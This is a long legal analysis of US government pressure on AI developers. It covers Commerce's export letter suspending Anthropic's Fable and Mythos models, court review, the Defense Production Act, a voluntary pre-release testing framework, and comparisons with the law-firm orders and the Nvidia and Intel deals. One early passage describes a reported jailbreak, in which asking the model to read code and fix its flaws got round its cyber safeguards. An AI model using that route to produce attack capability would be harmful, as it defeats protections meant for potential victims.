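Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 as a public version of its Mythos 5 model, with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to export either model anywhere or give any "foreign person" access, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

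Lutnick's order applied only to foreign persons, a category that includes anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, even if that person lives in the United States. It therefore covered both a customer in Toronto and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. With several months' warning, it might have built a system for checking citizenship.

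Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a copy of the letter cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe any evidence.

Officials told Anthropic more orally. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the examples it had seen revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

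David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described a much more serious problem. In his account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks.

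The government has not published that assessment, so outsiders cannot tell which account of the jailbreak is right. In the San Francisco case, the Pentagon had to file its record, and Judge Lin could see how little it contained. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it. That makes the missing explanation more important, but it doesn't prove the order was unreasonable, since a new jailbreak can change the risk overnight.

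### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the bureau sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that officials have regularly sent such letters to makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China.

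Lutnick cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act** lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the regulations** lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries.

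Neither is an obvious basis for a worldwide ban. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, including, for example, a nurse in Denmark. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using this power against every foreign person.

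It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreign user's question. Sending a copy of a model abroad would be an ordinary export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. Giving a foreign employee there the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, probably qualifies, but an ordinary user never receives the weights.

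Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws an analogy with conventional software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, which computers run, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. Commerce might argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, a method called distillation. But distillation resembles that laborious reconstruction, the possibility of which does not bring object code under the rule.

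BIS itself had taken the narrower view in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, telling companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

The government has a better argument about a model's outputs. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some AI outputs. Working instructions for attacking a foreign power grid might qualify. Most answers plainly would not, so Commerce would have to justify a total ban by showing that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous outputs from the rest. Lutnick's letter identified no controlled item that the models would help anyone develop.

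### What Congress took away from the courts

Those objections would give Anthropic a good chance in an ordinary APA case. But section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts functions exercised under the Act from the APA's main procedural rules and its whole chapter on judicial review, with two exceptions (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). A company therefore cannot ask a judge to cancel an export decision as arbitrary and capricious. Nor can it rely on section 558(b), as Anthropic did against the civilian agencies.

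The exemption is sensible because the government often needs to stop a shipment before it leaves, may have learned about the buyer from a spy, and may want to use the restriction in negotiations with another country. It makes less sense when the government uses export law to withdraw an American product from American customers.

Even without the APA, courts can still stop an agency that acts *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but this review is narrow. The leading export case is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put a Chinese spinning company on its export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The company argued that Congress had authorised the list for threats such as weapons and terrorism, and had mentioned human rights only in a different part of the statute.

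Judge Katsas, who later wrote the ruling against Anthropic, rejected the challenge. To win, the company had to show that Commerce had violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, not just misread the statute. He gave the executive additional deference because the case involved foreign policy, and relied on a clause letting the Secretary take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. The court also doubted that an agency acts ultra vires merely by breaking its own regulations. Two weeks earlier, in *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022), the same court had rejected an American company's similar challenge to strict liability for helping others break export rules.

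This standard would badly weaken the case against the June letter. The old advisory opinions are strong evidence of what "export" usually means, but they aren't statutory prohibitions. *Loper Bright* may not help much either, because it rests on section 706 of the APA, which Congress excluded here.

A better argument concerns the steps before an interim control. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler testified that "is informed" letters do not need the same interagency review as licence applications. That may be true, but it does not settle whether Mythos and Fable had gone through the separate process for emerging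 technologies. The government could reply that section 4817 itself gives informing a person of a licence requirement as an example of an interim control. A judge could reasonably find the statute unclear, in which case the government would win under *Changji*.

A company that defied the letter would get a fuller hearing. One exception in section 4821 preserves formal proceedings before the department imposes a civil penalty, and a criminal defendant could argue that remote access was never an export. But a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would defy the letter to test a legal theory.

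### The constitutional claims that survive

Congress needs much clearer language to keep constitutional claims out of court than to keep out statutory ones. The Supreme Court established this in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), after the CIA dismissed a technician who had disclosed that he was gay. The governing statute let the Director fire an employee whenever he "deem[ed]" it necessary or advisable in the national interest. The justices thought this wording gave courts no standard for judging whether the dismissal was wise, so Doe could not use the APA to argue that his dismissal violated the statute. He could still argue that it violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly ruled that out, and the Court said that doing so would raise a serious constitutional question.

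Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims, so courts should still be able to hear them. *Ralls*, the wind farm case, supports this because the D.C. Circuit heard the company's due process claim even though a statute expressly barred review of the president's decision.

Anthropic could have claimed that the government took away the use of valuable property and disrupted customer contracts without warning. The government would have answered that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreigners, and that a jailbreak can spread online within hours, which is a more convincing emergency than the Pentagon's in March. A judge might also accept a prompt hearing after the order, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. The remedy would probably have been a proper explanation and a chance to answer it, which would have helped only if officials were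 willing to change their minds.

Anthropic could also have made two First Amendment arguments. The first is that Commerce was continuing the administration's retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon. Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But Lutnick's letter contained none of the insults that had helped Anthropic in San Francisco, and the reported jailbreak gave him an independent reason for the order. Retaliation would have been much harder to prove here than in the case of February's measures.

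The second argument is that software is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online, but export rules restricted doing so. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts have not settled whether model weights or AI outputs receive the same protection. If they do, a licensing system would need clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge, none of which Anthropic had in June. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of weights should include these protections even while the question remains open.

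### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick began to relax the order after two weeks. On June 26 he allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic agreed to do in exchange:

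- look for security risks and address them
- report malicious activity to the government
- cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models

Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The most significant of these commitments is the promise about future models. A jailbreak of Fable might justify restricting Fable until Anthropic fixed the flaw, but it is harder to see how that flaw alone entitled the department to a role in later releases. Anthropic may have agreed willingly, because it had long supported government testing of dangerous models, but it was in a poor position to refuse while its best products were offline.

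Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to vacate the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its export powers. Legion dropped the case once it had access again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a July notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane.

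No court therefore decided whether remote access is an export. The restrictions lasted 18 days, about as long as Anthropic had needed to win its first injunction against the Pentagon in an unusually fast case. Another developer that receives such a letter will face the same legal uncertainty, and the department can point to a precedent in which the company obeyed.

### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

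Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

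The order describes this framework as voluntary and disclaims any authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but the government asked it to start with a limited one and received the partners' names. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company did not want such a process to become the long-term default. On July 8 the administration reportedly gave OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch.

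In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that this is licensing. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing system, but points out that the government withdrew one company's models ten days after disclaiming any licensing power, and that OpenAI then accepted a request it disliked. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August and kept it secret. Conner worries that a president could secretly favour a friendly developer, or let one political party use a new model before the other.

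Critics on the political right make the same main point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the programme as involuntary preapproval. Kessler's answer to a congressman in July supports both groups of critics. Asked what would make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path.

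A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves private releases, but two other people told CNBC that officials were dictating who could use the newest models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The government can also point out that no law requires a developer to join, that OpenAI waited only 12 days, and that it is prudent to test a model for hacking abilities before millions of people can use it. The framework also excludes openly available models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it is far from a general licence for AI.

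However, "licensing in practice" is a fair description for the few American companies with the most capable closed models. A company that has seen Anthropic's products disappear for 18 days will treat a request from the same government almost as a condition. Conner's inference about OpenAI's motives is weaker, because OpenAI also wanted good relations with the government for other reasons and may have shared some of the concern about security.

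Calling a programme voluntary affects developers' legal protections. Under section 558(c) of the APA, an agency normally has to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before withdrawing a licence that the law requires. A developer in a voluntary programme has no such licence. If the National Security Agency's director calls a model "covered", the government can argue that the designation has no legal consequences and therefore is not final agency action. If Commerce then sends an export letter, section 4821 applies. One writer for Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block a mandatory system without a statute behind it. That is probably right about a published regulation, but the government has been able to act without one.

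### Compelling a company to supply its model

Export controls can keep a model from its users. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use in February, might force a developer to serve a customer it would rather refuse. Congress passed the act at the start of the Korean War so that factories would put military needs first.

Under section 101 of the Act, the president may require a company to accept government orders and fill them before other work. Presidents have delegated this power to agencies, and the Pentagon uses it routinely. These contracts carry a priority rating, and a supplier that can't fill every order on time must fill the rated ones first. The same section lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Wilful disobedience is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

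The Act's usefulness to the Pentagon would have depended on what the Pentagon demanded. An order for the existing version of Claude Gov on its existing terms would have been easy to defend, because Anthropic already sold that product. But it would have been pointless, since the company was offering to keep supplying it.

An order for the same model without the bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance is a closer case. Anthropic could have complied without changing any software. The government could argue that a power to compel acceptance of an order means little if the supplier can write restrictions into the order. It could also rely on the allocation power, which Congress framed broadly.

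Anthropic would answer that the Act governs who gets a product first, not what the product is or the terms of sale. The existing regulations support this argument, because they let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something the supplier does not supply. Anthropic had applied the two bans to the Pentagon from the beginning, so they look like established terms. It is less clear whether a usage policy is a term *of sale*, and no court has decided. The Commerce Department could also rewrite the regulation.

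An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would be the most far-reaching demand under the Defense Production Act. The government's best precedent is from the 2020 pandemic, when President Trump used the Act to direct General Motors to make ventilators, which it had not previously sold. But GM was already preparing to make them and did not fight the order. An unwilling developer would argue that it does not supply the product the government wants, and that section 101 lets the government order goods but not force engineers to invent them.

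A developer could also raise the First Amendment. Apple did so in 2016, when a court ordered it to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that code is speech, so the order compelled it to speak. The government dropped the case after the FBI found another way into the phone, and the court never ruled on the argument. Anthropic's claim might be stronger than Apple's, because it trains Claude to follow a written set of values. But the more a model resembles a weapon component, the less a judge may see its behaviour as the company's speech.

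The Act's APA exemption is narrower than the one for export controls. Section 709 exempts regulations under the Act from the APA's procedural rules, sections 551 to 559, but not from its chapter on judicial review. In principle, a company could therefore ask a court to review an agency's final order under section 706. But section 101 covers orders that the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and *Webster* shows that the word "deem" can leave little room for review. A judge would be more likely to decide whether the Act permits compelled retraining than whether the military needed it.

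The power is also temporary. When Hegseth made his threat, the main provisions of the Act, including section 101, were due to expire on September 30, 2026. An order after that date would need a further extension from Congress.

### When the president gives the order

A company has another problem if the president signs the order himself, because the APA covers agencies and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not one. Massachusetts had lost a House seat after the Commerce Department changed how the census counted federal employees overseas, and the state argued that the change was arbitrary. But the Secretary's count had no final effect until the president sent the results to Congress, and the Court would not extend the APA to the president without an express statement from Congress. It still considered the state's constitutional claims, which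 failed.

*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) further limited judicial review of presidential decisions. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that officials had violated the base-closure statute. The president had again made the final decision, so the APA did not apply, and the challengers could not avoid this limit by calling the statutory violation a constitutional one. The Court held that judges cannot review how a president uses discretion granted by statute.

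These cases leave room for suits against the officials who carry out a president's order. President Clinton barred companies that permanently replaced striking workers from large federal contracts. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit reviewed his order through a suit against the Labor Secretary and struck it down because it conflicted with federal labour law. The case helps AI developers because it shows that a president cannot override another statute even when choosing the government's suppliers. But a developer has to identify a conflicting law, which Anthropic failed to do when it challenged Trump's February directive on this ground.

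*Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, sets the outer limit of these powers. Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike that he said would leave soldiers short of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he had no authority to do so. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

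Justice Jackson's concurring opinion in Youngstown has become more influential than the majority's. He thought a president was strongest when acting with Congress's authorisation, on uncertain ground when Congress had been silent, and weakest when defying its will. On that reasoning, a president could not order every developer to get his permission before releasing a model, or seize Anthropic's model weights simply because the country was at war. If Congress let the priority power in the Defense Production Act lapse, he would struggle to claim the same power under the Constitution.

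A president who cites a statute is harder to stop, even when the statute fits badly. Truman relied on his own constitutional authority, which gave the steel companies a clear constitutional claim. A modern president could cite the export laws or the Defense Production Act and argue that, under *Dalton*, any complaint is only statutory. Courts can still ask whether the statute gives him the power at all. But under the export laws, at least, the company would have to show an extreme error. It would also need a judge to act before the pressure led to an agreement.

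## The law-firm orders: threats, informal pressure and settlement

Between March 6 and April 9, 2025, President Trump signed executive orders punishing five large American law firms. Four of them sued and won in the district court. The fifth, Paul Weiss, made a deal with him six days after its order. Eight firms that had not received an order also made deals.

These firms don't develop AI, but their experience shows how well pressure can work even when the targets have a strong legal case and judges act within days. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic a year later was similar, because both times the government pressured the target through its customers.

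### What the orders did

The five orders imposed almost identical penalties, which Judge Amir Ali summarised in *American Bar Association v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). They told agencies to:

- suspend the security clearances of the firm's employees
- make government contractors disclose any business with the firm, review those contractors' contracts and move to end the firm's own
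- limit the employees' access to federal buildings and officials
- stop hiring people from the firm

The first order named Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and, in 2020, clients who defeated nearly all of the Trump campaign's election lawsuits. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Howell (2025) noted that the lawyers who had commissioned opposition research on Trump in 2016 had left the firm years before the order.

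The rule about contractors threatened Perkins Coie's income most directly. The firm's 15 largest clients provided almost a quarter of its revenue, and all of them held or competed for government contracts or subcontracts. In the four business days before Howell first blocked the order, officials cancelled two meetings with the firm's lawyers. One client, for whom the firm had already done more than $1 million of work, hired other lawyers.

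### Why the four firms won

| Firm | Order (2025) | First temporary block | Final district court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | March 6 | March 12 | May 2 |
| Jenner & Block | March 25 | March 28 | May 23 |
| WilmerHale | March 27 | March 28 | May 27 |
| Susman Godfrey | April 9 | April 15 | June 27 |

The APA does not cover the president, so the firms relied mainly on the Constitution. Howell ruled for Perkins Coie on eight of its nine claims and found it unnecessary to decide the ninth. In WilmerHale's case, Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) struck down the whole order. *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* records that every court that had ruled on one of these orders by then had permanently blocked it in full.

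The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a firm for its speech, its clients or the lawsuits it brings. Motive is usually hard to prove, but here it was written into the orders. Judge John Bates wrote in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* that the order against the firm "makes no bones about why it chose its target".

The government also accused Perkins Coie of unlawful diversity practices, such as following a certification scheme that requires firms to consider a wider range of candidates for senior jobs. Howell noted that more than 360 firms had earned the same certification, yet the president had singled out only a few, and the government could not plausibly explain the choice. An AI developer could make the same argument if officials penalised it for a feature that its competitors' models share.

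**Due process.** Howell held that the order took away the firm's liberty to petition the government, which includes going to court, because it punished the firm partly for lawsuits it had filed. She did not have to decide how much process the president owed the firm, because he had given it none.

This holding is narrow because Howell did not rule on Perkins Coie's arguments that the order had also damaged its reputation, its lawyers' right to follow their profession and its contracts with clients. Her reasoning would apply directly to an AI company that officials punished for suing the government, but a company that had never sued would still have to satisfy the stigma-plus test or identify some other protected interest.

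### The appeals

On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals, which would have left all four rulings standing. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal* reports that the department changed its mind within 24 hours. The Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reports that the court let the department continue its appeals.

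The department argues that the lower courts have intruded on the president's constitutional powers. In April it added a fallback argument, listed in Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*, that the judges should examine each section of the orders separately and uphold some even if they strike down others. Courts often sever the lawful parts of a measure from the unlawful ones. But if the president imposed every penalty to punish the same speech, each section has the same improper motive even when examined separately.

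Judges Srinivasan, Pillard and Rao heard the appeals on May 14, 2026. The court had scheduled 40 minutes, but the argument lasted about two hours and dealt largely with security clearances, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The government's lawyer said that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason, even race or religion, as Foretek (2026) reports in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*.

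Two of the judges pressed the government on how far that power went. Rao, who later joined the ruling against Anthropic, asked whether precedent allowed the court to decide the question. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) quoted lawyers who expected the firms to win overall but thought the government had its best chance on clearances. It reported that a ruling was expected within weeks.

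AI developers' staff also need clearances to support classified systems. If courts cannot review decisions to revoke those clearances, a president could remove a developer from that work without using either supply chain statute.

### The nine firms that settled

Nine firms promised free legal work for causes that they and the president support:

| Firms | Pledge from each |
|---|---|
| Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, A&O Shearman, Simpson Thacher | $125 million |
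| Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank, Cadwalader | $100 million |
| Paul Weiss | $40 million |
| **Total** | **$940 million** |

The firms also made concessions on diversity programmes, hiring or their choice of clients. In return, Trump cancelled the order against Paul Weiss and did not issue orders against the others.

All nine firms settled after Howell had temporarily blocked the first order, so they knew that a judge considered it probably unlawful. Brad Karp, then chairman of Paul Weiss, told his staff that clients had said they would leave, and that even if the firm won in court, they would still think the administration regarded it as an enemy. He did not think the firm could survive a long dispute.

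The evidence of a threat differs from firm to firm. Paul Weiss already had an order against it. Willkie Farr's leaders said they had learned that the president intended to issue one against their firm. Skadden's executive partner believed an order was coming, while Milbank's chairman pointed to the administration's concerns about big firms and its orders against others. These accounts come from a complaint by the American Bar Association (ABA), and Ali had to assume they were true at that stage of the case.

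The firms remained at risk after making the deals. Howell observed that the published terms seemed only to "forestall, rather than eliminate, the threat" of an order. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed communications with Boris Epshteyn, the president's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals, from the nine firms that settled and the four that had sued. Some of the nine feared a new order if they resisted, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Masnick's *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (2026).

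Masnick is scathing about the firms that settled, but he relays another commentator's view that they had not fared badly. It is unclear how much of the promised work they have done. Settling also hurt the firms commercially. Several partners left Paul Weiss to start their own firm, and by June 2025 at least 11 large companies were reportedly moving work to firms that had fought the orders.

### When persuasion becomes a threat

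The orders against the five firms were public documents that a court could review and strike down. Most of the other firms settled because of what officials had said or might do, and the Supreme Court's rules for that kind of informal pressure come from a dispute about paperbacks.

In 1956 Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from indecent reading. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone. It sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done in response. One wholesaler stopped selling the listed books and collected unsold copies from shops, although no court had found the books obscene.

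Four publishers sued and won in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). The Court did not accept that the wholesaler had acted voluntarily, because people do not lightly ignore an official's thinly veiled threat to have them prosecuted. It also objected that the commission gave publishers no notice or hearing and that no judge supervised its lists.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the principle to a regulator. Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, was investigating insurance sold to members of the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that after a 2018 school shooting she privately told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups.

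The justices unanimously held that this would violate the First Amendment if the association could prove it. Vullo could criticise the association and urge insurers to drop it. But officials may not "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression", a passage that Howell quoted against the order on Perkins Coie. To tell persuasion from coercion, the Court considered four factors, none of them decisive by itself:

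- the official's words and tone
- whether the official has power over the recipient
- whether the recipient understood the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences

Despite the association's victory, a federal appeals court in New York held in July 2025 that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases clearly showed that their conduct was unlawful. Qualified immunity does not prevent an injunction, so a company under pressure has more to gain by suing while the threat remains than afterwards.

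### Proving that the pressure worked

A month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users had sued, alleging that federal officials pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Officials had pushed hard, sometimes angrily, and the record ran to more than 26,000 pages. The challengers still lost, six to three, because they lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

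Causation was hard to prove because the platforms had begun removing such posts before much of the contact with officials and had their own reasons to continue. Each user therefore had to connect a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's decision about that user's posts. To get an injunction, they also had to show that this would probably happen again, and by then the officials' communications with the platforms had slowed considerably.

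Justice Alito, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, thought one of the users had shown enough to sue. He warned that officials would learn to coerce more skilfully. The majority's concern was also reasonable. Companies change their policies for many reasons, and a looser rule would let almost any dissatisfied user sue over an official's conversation with a platform.

A company that officials threaten directly has an easier task than those users because it knows who called, what they asked for and why it agreed. Its customers would face the *Murthy* problem, because they would have to show that the company changed its product under pressure rather than for commercial or safety reasons.

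To sue over threats that officials have not yet carried out, the ABA alleges that the five orders, nine settlements and White House statements together reveal an unwritten policy of punishing firms for their speech. Its members include lawyers who take the kinds of cases that had led to orders against other firms, and some firms had begun to decline such cases.

The government did not dispute that the ABA had stated valid First Amendment claims. It argued that the alleged policy was speculation and that any threat had passed by June 2025, when the ABA sued. Judge Ali let the case continue on March 31, 2026. When Trump announced the first order, an aide confirmed that the administration was looking at 15 or more other firms. Four of the five orders and all nine settlements came after a court blocked the first order. Two weeks before the ABA sued, the press reported that White House officials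 wanted the threat to continue. The ABA must still prove its allegations.

### A phone call leaves little to review

An ordinary APA case would probably have failed earlier, because a phone call asking for a concession is rarely final agency action. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 followed this kind of request.

Such a call also leaves no administrative record. The only evidence may be the company's notes and the official's memory, and the official can say he was merely explaining his concerns. The ABA's attempt to obtain Epshteyn's communications shows a further difficulty. He did not work for the government, so some of the most important messages may never have entered an agency's files.

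If the company agrees to the official's demands, a judge has little to cancel, even if willing to do so. The company has changed its own policy or signed a contract, the official has no reason to issue the threatened order, and the people who know most about the threat have promised to cooperate. Paul Weiss's settlement removed the order that the firm could have challenged.

A First Amendment claim can fill part of this gap because it does not generally depend on final agency action. But *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, so they are much less useful to a company that officials have pressed for money, shares or a contract term.

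### Other AI companies and the Pentagon's terms

A buyer may lawfully refuse to buy unless it gets the terms it wants, and saying so is ordinary bargaining. Pressure looks more like coercion when officials threaten to damage the company's business with others, or to use a power that Congress gave them for a different purpose. By that measure, Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic was a documented threat, because it threatened penalties well beyond ending the contract.

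Anthropic's main competitors accepted some version of the "any lawful use" term:

| Company | Reported agreement | Conditions made public |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Accepted all lawful uses on classified systems in February 2026, before the ultimatum | None |
| OpenAI | Accepted all lawful purposes in a deal announced on February 27 | Runs its models only in the cloud, keeps its own safeguards and involves its own cleared staff; the contract refers to existing legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
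| Google | Accepted any lawful government purpose in April | The contract says the models are not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations |

After criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI renegotiated its contract in early March. The new terms barred the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from private companies. This limit was close to Amodei's main concern, so the Pentagon may have objected more to Anthropic's insistence on enforcing its own policy than to the limit itself. However, the two companies' terms were worded differently, and "intentional" is open to interpretation.

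There is no public evidence that officials threatened xAI, OpenAI or Google. The Pentagon's January policy applied to every AI supplier, and each company had good commercial reasons to accept it, including the chance to take over Anthropic's work. Altman opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer all developers the same terms.

But OpenAI and Google reached their agreements knowing what had happened, or was about to happen, to a competitor that refused. Outsiders cannot tell how much this influenced them. A court applying *Murthy* would probably find that they had their own reasons for agreeing.

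### Nvidia's revenue and Intel's shares

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The company wrote off about $4.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for permission and met Trump in early August. The government then agreed to grant licences to Nvidia and its competitor AMD in return for 15 percent of their revenue from the chips they sold in China. Trump said publicly that he had first asked for 20 percent.

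Nvidia had much to gain, since 85 percent of the revenue from a large market is better than none, and nobody has produced evidence that the government threatened to punish the company if it declined. In that sense the deal was voluntary. But the government was selling export licences. Congress authorised export controls to protect national security and foreign policy, and if the chips were dangerous in Chinese hands, a payment to the Treasury would not make them safer. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids fees for processing a licence application, and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports.

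Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not put the arrangement into a regulation, so there was no rule to challenge. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to China in exchange for a 25 percent share. In January 2026 the government turned that share into a tariff, which it collected when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. This made it harder to argue that the charge was an export tax. Nvidia had no reason to sue over a deal that reopened a market, and few others would have standing.

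The Intel deal began with more open pressure. On August 7, 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign immediately over his business ties to China. Tan met Trump four days later. On August 22 Intel agreed to sell the government a stake of about 10 percent for $8.9 billion. Of that money, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had already won under the CHIPS Act of 2022 but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

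Trump later said that Tan had come wanting to keep his job and had ended up giving the United States $10 billion. Both the demand for Tan's resignation and Trump's belief that it helped are well documented. No public record shows an official threatening to withhold the grants unless Intel handed over shares, although the government controlled money that Intel needed.

Intel also had ordinary business reasons to agree. It was losing money and short of customers for its factories, and the deal removed conditions that could have let the government reclaim earlier grants. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most questions. Unlike a phone call, the deal left a signed contract and public filings, but a company that agreed to sell its shares is unlikely to ask a judge to undo the sale.

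### Why a company with a strong case may settle

Larch, the invented supplier of port software, illustrates the choice. The numbers are also invented. Suppose the Secretary of Ports calls Larch's founder before sending any letter and demands $40 million of free software. If Larch refuses, he will exclude it and warn his contractors to avoid it. Larch's lawyers put its chance of winning in court at 90 percent.

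| Expected cost | Fight | Settle |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | $5 million | – |
| Customers who leave before a court acts | $60 million | – |
| 10 percent chance of losing the case and a further $340 million of business | $34 million | – |
| Free software | – | $40 million |
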